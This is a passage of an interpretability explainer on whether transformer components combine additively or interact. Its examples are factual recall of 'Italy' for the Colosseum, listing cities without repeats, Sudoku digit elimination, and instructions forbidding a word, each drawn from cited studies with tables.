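A toy model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is divisible by 2, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. A constant gives "false" a logit of 1.5, so "true" has the higher logit only when the number is divisible by both 2 and 3.

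| Number | From divisibility by 2 | From divisibility by 3 | Logit of "true" | Logit of "false" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | false |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | false |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | false |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | true |

The answers are always right, although neither component tests for divisibility by 6. A model that had memorised the multiples of 6 would give the same answers without being additive.

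The logits of "true" pass the additivity test, since 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The toy model still computes a logical AND, because the logit of "true" exceeds that of "false" only when both contributions are present. Comparing the two logits has the same effect as the threshold in the "Michael Jordan" neuron. However, for the number 12, "true" leads by 0.5, which gives it a probability of only 62%. Multiplying every number in the model by 10 would raise this to 99%.

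### Four mechanisms behind "Italy"

Chughtai and colleagues sorted the attention heads using direct logit attribution, split by source position. For each relation, they measured how much a head added to the right answer's logit from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens, averaged over prompts. They called it a subject head if it added more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

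Subject heads copy facts about the subject, often whether or not those facts are relevant to the prompt. For example, on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head significantly raised the score for "basketball", which the researchers call misfiring. They also applied individual heads directly to the vector at the subject's last token, and a head that normally finds an athlete's sport produced "fight" for the Colosseum. Misfiring helps explain why irrelevant facts about a subject rank so high in the final predictions. For "Michael Jordan plays in the league called the", the model ranked "NBA" first and "United States" seventh.

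Relation heads raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation. For "is in the country of", the most important head raised words such as "territory" and "countries", along with the names of many countries. The names it raised most were much the same for every subject. The researchers also replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs from prompts about other subjects. For sports, this did no harm on average, but for countries, it slightly reduced the right answer's lead over the other subject's answer. In this model, then, the outputs of relation heads depend very little on the subject.

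Mixed heads copy from both places. The table shows how much two of these heads added to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt.

| Head | Source | Italy | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 22 | "The Colosseum" | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Layer 23, head 22 | "is in the country of" | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Layer 26, head 8 | "The Colosseum" | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| Layer 26, head 8 | "is in the country of" | 0.11 | 0.10 |

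The head in layer 26 favours "Rome", but the two heads together favour "Italy" by about 0.2. "Italy" and "Rome" also gained from the relation's words, although these don't mention the Colosseum, so some information about the subject must have reached those words already. When the researchers stopped the earlier relation words from attending to the subject, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth place in what the layer 23 head copied from the relation. The same intervention made no difference for the Eiffel Tower or the Taj Mahal.

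The fourth mechanism is the feed-forward layers at the last position, which raise the scores of many possible answers to the relation without favouring the right one. For the Eiffel Tower, their combined output gave the highest scores to "Niger", "Burk" (the start of "Burkina Faso") and "Georgia".

The team attributed 18% of the right answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to feed-forward layers, after leaving out several components that lowered the logit. They also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits and measured the loss. The next table gives their results as typical probabilities for the right answer, calculated as e raised to the power of minus the average loss.

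| Contribution removed | "is in the country of" | "plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 51% |
| Subject heads | 17% | 45% |
| Relation heads | 2% | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 9% | 5% |
| Feed-forward layers | 21% | 2% |

Removing relation heads hurt predictions of countries the most, even though these heads barely distinguish Italy from Albania. Without them, the model can predict a word that isn't a country. Measuring only how much higher "Italy" scores than "Albania" would not have revealed this.

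Some heads rank "Italy" first by themselves, so this example is less extreme than the completion of ACETYLCHOLINE, where no path ranked the right token first. Addition makes the prediction more reliable, but it isn't the only reason "Italy" scores highly.

The dataset is small, with 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations and only seven subjects for "is in the country of". Chughtai and colleagues kept a prompt only if the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it was usually first. They therefore can't tell from these prompts how often addition leads to a wrong answer. They also chose facts with clear categories and common answers, such as sports and cities, where two overlapping lists are easiest to find.

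### What later work has confirmed and revised

In 2023, researchers proposed that information about the relation first reaches the last position, and attention heads then use it to extract only the requested fact. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads that worked this way. One of them attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city.

*InversionView* (2024) supports the additive account. Its method for reading the information in a vector showed that 25 attention heads mostly moved a subject's main attribute, such as a person's profession. According to the paper, addition could also explain the 2023 results, because those experiments measured each attention layer as a whole instead of its separate heads.

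*Paths Not Taken* (2025) tested prompts in English and other languages. In layers 10 to 20, blocking attention from the last position to the subject or the relation caused large drops in performance. The prediction therefore depends on information from both, but this would be true whether their effects added up or interacted.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, instead describe recall as a sequence of steps. They gave GPT-2 Small 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The logit lens showed the country's name at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. In their account, attention heads bring "France" to the last position, a feed-forward layer strengthens or erases the outputs of individual heads, and a deep feed-forward layer shifts the residual stream towards "Paris". They found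 the same general pattern in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The two accounts may be closer than they look. Lv and colleagues approximated the output of each feed-forward layer as a weighted sum of that layer's inputs and head outputs, plus a constant vector. Apart from the effect of normalisation, a constant vector adds the same amount to the score of "Paris" whatever the country. It can raise the scores of capitals in general, but it can't favour Paris for France and Rome for Italy, so that difference must come from what the heads supplied. One of the two main heads could already turn some countries into their capitals. In this approximation, "Paris" again gets the highest score because it fits both "France" and "capital".

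But addition can't recall every set of facts. Suppose Anna was born in London and died in Paris, while Boris was born in Paris and died in London. As with the "smile" and "frown" sentences, adding a fixed amount for the name to a fixed amount for the relation can't give the right city every time. Both cities are associated with both people and fit both relations, so the list for the person and the list for the relation share more than one entry. The Colosseum prompt avoids this problem because the Colosseum is in only one country.

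A transformer can recall a fact by adding a vector for the subject to a vector for the relation, then applying a non-linear layer to the sum. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) constructs a transformer that does this. Its attention heads place the two vectors in separate sets of dimensions, and a feed-forward layer maps their sum to the right answer for that pair. The construction proves that such a transformer can exist, but not that training produces one.

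Dates create a similar difficulty in real text, since who is president of a country depends on the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined such questions in four open-weight models and found two routes from the year to the answer. In one, the year changes the vector at the subject's last token, and the relation changes how much each attention head reads from that vector. In the other, the last position attends to the year directly, and its feed-forward layers use this information to make the answer that was right at the time more likely. The contributions of the two routes add up, and the models use both for most questions.

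This revises the view that subject heads copy the same facts regardless of the relation. The relation affects how heads read the subject, so the first route includes an interaction, although its result is still added to the second route's. Chughtai and colleagues had already seen signs of more interaction in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One of its heads attended only to the relation, yet raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's words from attending to the subject, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every player.

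### Listing answers without repeating any

Some questions have several right answers. A model asked for three cities in China has to recall Chinese cities and avoid the ones it has already named. Yan and Jia studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct do this in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025). They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed only the lists in which all three answers were correct.

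| Question | Subjects tested | Correct lists, Llama | Correct lists, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 | 116 |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 | 206 |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 | 965 |

A model could avoid repetition by recalling a different city each time. Yan and Jia found that the models instead raise all the answers at every step, including those they have already given, and then lower the repeated ones. With invented logits, the third step of the list might look like this:

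| | Beijing | Shanghai | Guangzhou | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of Chinese cities | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Suppression of earlier answers | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Recall alone favours Beijing. Suppression alone can't distinguish Guangzhou from Paris. The total gives Guangzhou 92%.

The researchers found these stages by applying the unembedding to the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers at the last position. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the logit of the subject's name, such as "China". From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward layers raised the logits of all three answers much more strongly than attention did. From about layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowered their logits, and the feed-forward layers lowered them further. In these late layers, attention also lowered the logit of the subject's name, which stops the model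 from answering "China".

To test how much the subject and the earlier answers mattered, they then added noise to the vectors of one or the other, restored the original output of selected components, and measured how much of the next answer's probability returned. The largest recovery was about 0.55 for both the subject and the earlier answers, so neither was a minor influence.

A city already in the list lowers its own score, but it also helps to raise the scores of the remaining cities, which Yan and Jia hadn't expected. When they blocked attention from the last position to "Beijing", the feed-forward layers raised the remaining cities' scores less. They suggest that the model may be reusing computation from earlier answers.

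The parts of the final sum appear to add together, but the experiments don't establish whether they are independent. Yan and Jia tested whether separate heads handle recall and suppression by counting how often each head strongly raised or lowered the logit of a relevant token. Heads that often raised logits also tended to lower them often, which Yan and Jia take as a sign that the two tasks may not be independent. The pattern could also partly reflect the size of each head's outputs, since a head with large outputs would more often cause strong changes in both directions. Their analysis relies mainly on the logit lens, and they used a single prompt template for each model and type of question.

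### Eliminating digits in Sudoku

In Sudoku, a player fills a 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles rather than on natural language. Its vocabulary consists of 729 tokens that each put one digit in one cell, plus a few markers. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

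Many heads in the middle layers attend to particular rows, columns or boxes, or to groups of three. For example, a head for one column lowers the logits of tokens that would place a digit in that column if the digit is already there, and raises them if it is missing.

The researchers took three such heads, one at a time, and replaced each head's output with that head's average output over many puzzles. They then measured the logits of illegal moves in the area the head covers and in a similar area elsewhere.

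| Area the head covers | Change in that area | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| The central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Without the head, illegal moves in its own area became more plausible, and those elsewhere became slightly less plausible. Each head therefore suppresses illegal moves in its own area.

Suppose a Sudoku cell's row already contains 1, 2 and 3, its column contains 4, 5 and 6, and its box contains 7 and 8. The row leaves six possible digits, the column six and the box seven, but only 9 is allowed by all three. If every digit starts with the same logit and each rule lowers the logits of the digits it excludes by 1.5, then 9 has the highest score, with a probability of 36% among the nine digits. If each rule lowered them by 5 instead, the probability would be 95%. Hinton's products of experts can likewise produce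 a sharp distribution by multiplying several broad ones.

Kniazev and Fijalkow examined over a million cases in which a cell had only one legal digit. In 98.8% of them, elimination had given that digit the highest score of the nine before the trained model's last feed-forward layer.

The model also selects which cell to fill next, using a non-linear step. In the last feed-forward layer, 91 neurons each become active when one particular cell has a single legal digit left, and each of the 81 cells has at least one such neuron. Adding up a separate amount for each excluded digit couldn't produce this response, because excluding one more digit matters only when seven others are already excluded.

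An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount, so it selects the cell, while the earlier eliminations select the digit. The researchers tested this on 1,000 grids with two cells that each had only one legal digit. The model was about to fill one of these cells, and they replaced the activations of that cell's neurons with their averages. The logit of the correct move in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit of the correct move in the other cell rose by 0.66.

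They also tested whether the model uses its record of the rows, columns and boxes. In 300 grids, they changed the vector at the last position to indicate that the next digit was already in its cell's row, column and box. Making this change at layer 4 lowered the digit's logit by about 25 on average, from about 17, and the model almost always chose a different move.

The study covers one small architecture and one puzzle. Sudoku also has exact rules that apply separately to rows, columns and boxes, which probably makes it easier for separate heads to specialise. Few constraints in ordinary text are as strict or as easy to separate.

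### When a prompt forbids a word

A user might ask for the capital of France and add "Do not use the word 'Paris'". The question makes "Paris" more likely, and the instruction has to outweigh that effect. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested such instructions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model. The 2,500 prompts included facts, idioms and everyday knowledge, and each asked for a single word. Rana first measured the probability of the expected word without the instruction, then forbade that word and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

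The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when the word's original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. Simple addition would produce a rise like this. If the instruction always lowered the word's logit by 3 relative to the other tokens, it would reduce a probability of 50% to about 5%, but one of 99% only to 83%.

A fixed subtraction can't explain the differences between words that started out equally probable. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word, which happened for 624 prompts. Among words with an original probability of at least 80%, the instruction lowered the probability by an average of 90 percentage points in successes but only 19 in failures. Among words below 20%, it lowered the probability by 2 points in successes and raised it by 41 in failures. Part of this contrast comes from the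 definition, since a failure requires the word to be probable after the instruction. But an instruction with a constant negative effect could never raise the word's probability.

Rana attributes the increase to priming, because the instruction has to mention "Paris" and the mention itself cues the word. The word became more probable in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes, so priming is a risk but doesn't account for most failures. In another 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough, and in the remaining 33% it had little effect.

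Rana found that the model attends more to "Paris" than to "Do not" in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this attention pattern doesn't distinguish the two. The first version of the paper lacked the comparison with successes. Rana corrected this and several other errors, and reran every experiment.

#### How successes and failures diverge

The logit lens showed almost no probability for the forbidden word before layer 22, counting from 0. Rana compared successes and failures among the words with the highest original probabilities. Without the instruction, the final probability of the word's first token was 0.93 in the prompts where the instruction would succeed and 0.94 in those where it would fail. With the instruction, the probability rose in both groups at first. In successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22, while in failures it kept rising to 0.86.

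For the same group of words with the instruction present, direct logit attribution gave the following contributions to the forbidden word's logit in the last layer.

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |

In failures, the feed-forward layer raised the forbidden word more than in successes, and attention lowered it less. The feed-forward difference was about seven times as large as the attention difference. These figures include any amount that a component added to every token, so they don't show how the forbidden word's lead over other tokens changed.

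To test cause and effect, Rana ran 250 prompts with the instruction and, one layer at a time, replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from the run without the instruction. Replacing it at any one of layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect.

| Layer replaced | Change in successes | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 24 to 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
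| 26 | +0.24 | −0.11 to −0.14 |
| 27 | +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The result for layer 27 is just the average difference between the two runs, because the vector after the last layer determines the whole prediction. The earlier layers are more informative. In successes, replacing the vector at layer 25 restored little of the word's probability, since the last two layers could still use the instruction at earlier positions to suppress the word again. This suggests most of the suppression happens in those two layers. In failures, replacing the vector at layer 24 already removed the whole average increase, so the priming seems to take effect earlier than successful suppression.

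Replacing the attention output of any one layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention accounts for the result. Rana suggests avoiding the forbidden word, for example by writing "Do not mention any cities", but didn't test such alternatives. All the results come from one model and one-word answers, and longer responses may behave differently.

### Intersection and elimination

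In the Colosseum prompt, two sets of tokens have their scores raised, and the answer is in both sets. Similarly, in the Dallas prompt, features for Texas and for capitals both support "Austin". Sudoku works mainly by elimination, since several rules each exclude some digits. Listing cities combines both methods, because the model first raises the scores of cities that fit the question and then excludes those it has already used. An instruction not to say "Paris" requires eliminating a single token.

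Intersection and elimination can produce the same softmax output, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The distinction still helps a researcher decide what to look for, since someone who searched only for components that raise the logit of "Guangzhou" would overlook the heads that lower the logit of "Beijing".

The studies differ more in what they show about addition and interaction.

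| Case | Evidence of addition | Evidence of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | Relation heads give nearly the same output for every subject | In a larger model, what a head copies from the relation depends on the subject |
| List of cities | The model raises all the answers, then lowers those already given | Earlier answers change how strongly feed-forward layers raise new ones |
| Sudoku | Heads lower illegal digits in their own areas | Neurons respond only when one legal digit remains |
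| Forbidden word | Attention and feed-forward layers push the same logit in opposite directions | The instruction lowers the word's probability in some prompts and raises it in others |

The Colosseum study has the most direct evidence for independent contributions, because the relation heads hardly responded when the researchers changed the subject. The Sudoku study shows the clearest interaction, in neurons whose trigger and effect are known.

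None of the four studies reports the full additivity test, which would be simplest to run on the forbidden word. A researcher could compare a question that strongly suggests "Paris" with a neutral one, each with and without the instruction forbidding that word. If the instruction changed the logit of "Paris", relative to a fixed alternative, by the same amount after both questions, the two signals would be additive for that pair of questions. Rana's results suggest the amount would often differ, but they are averages of probabilities over different questions, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from an interaction between the question and the instruction.
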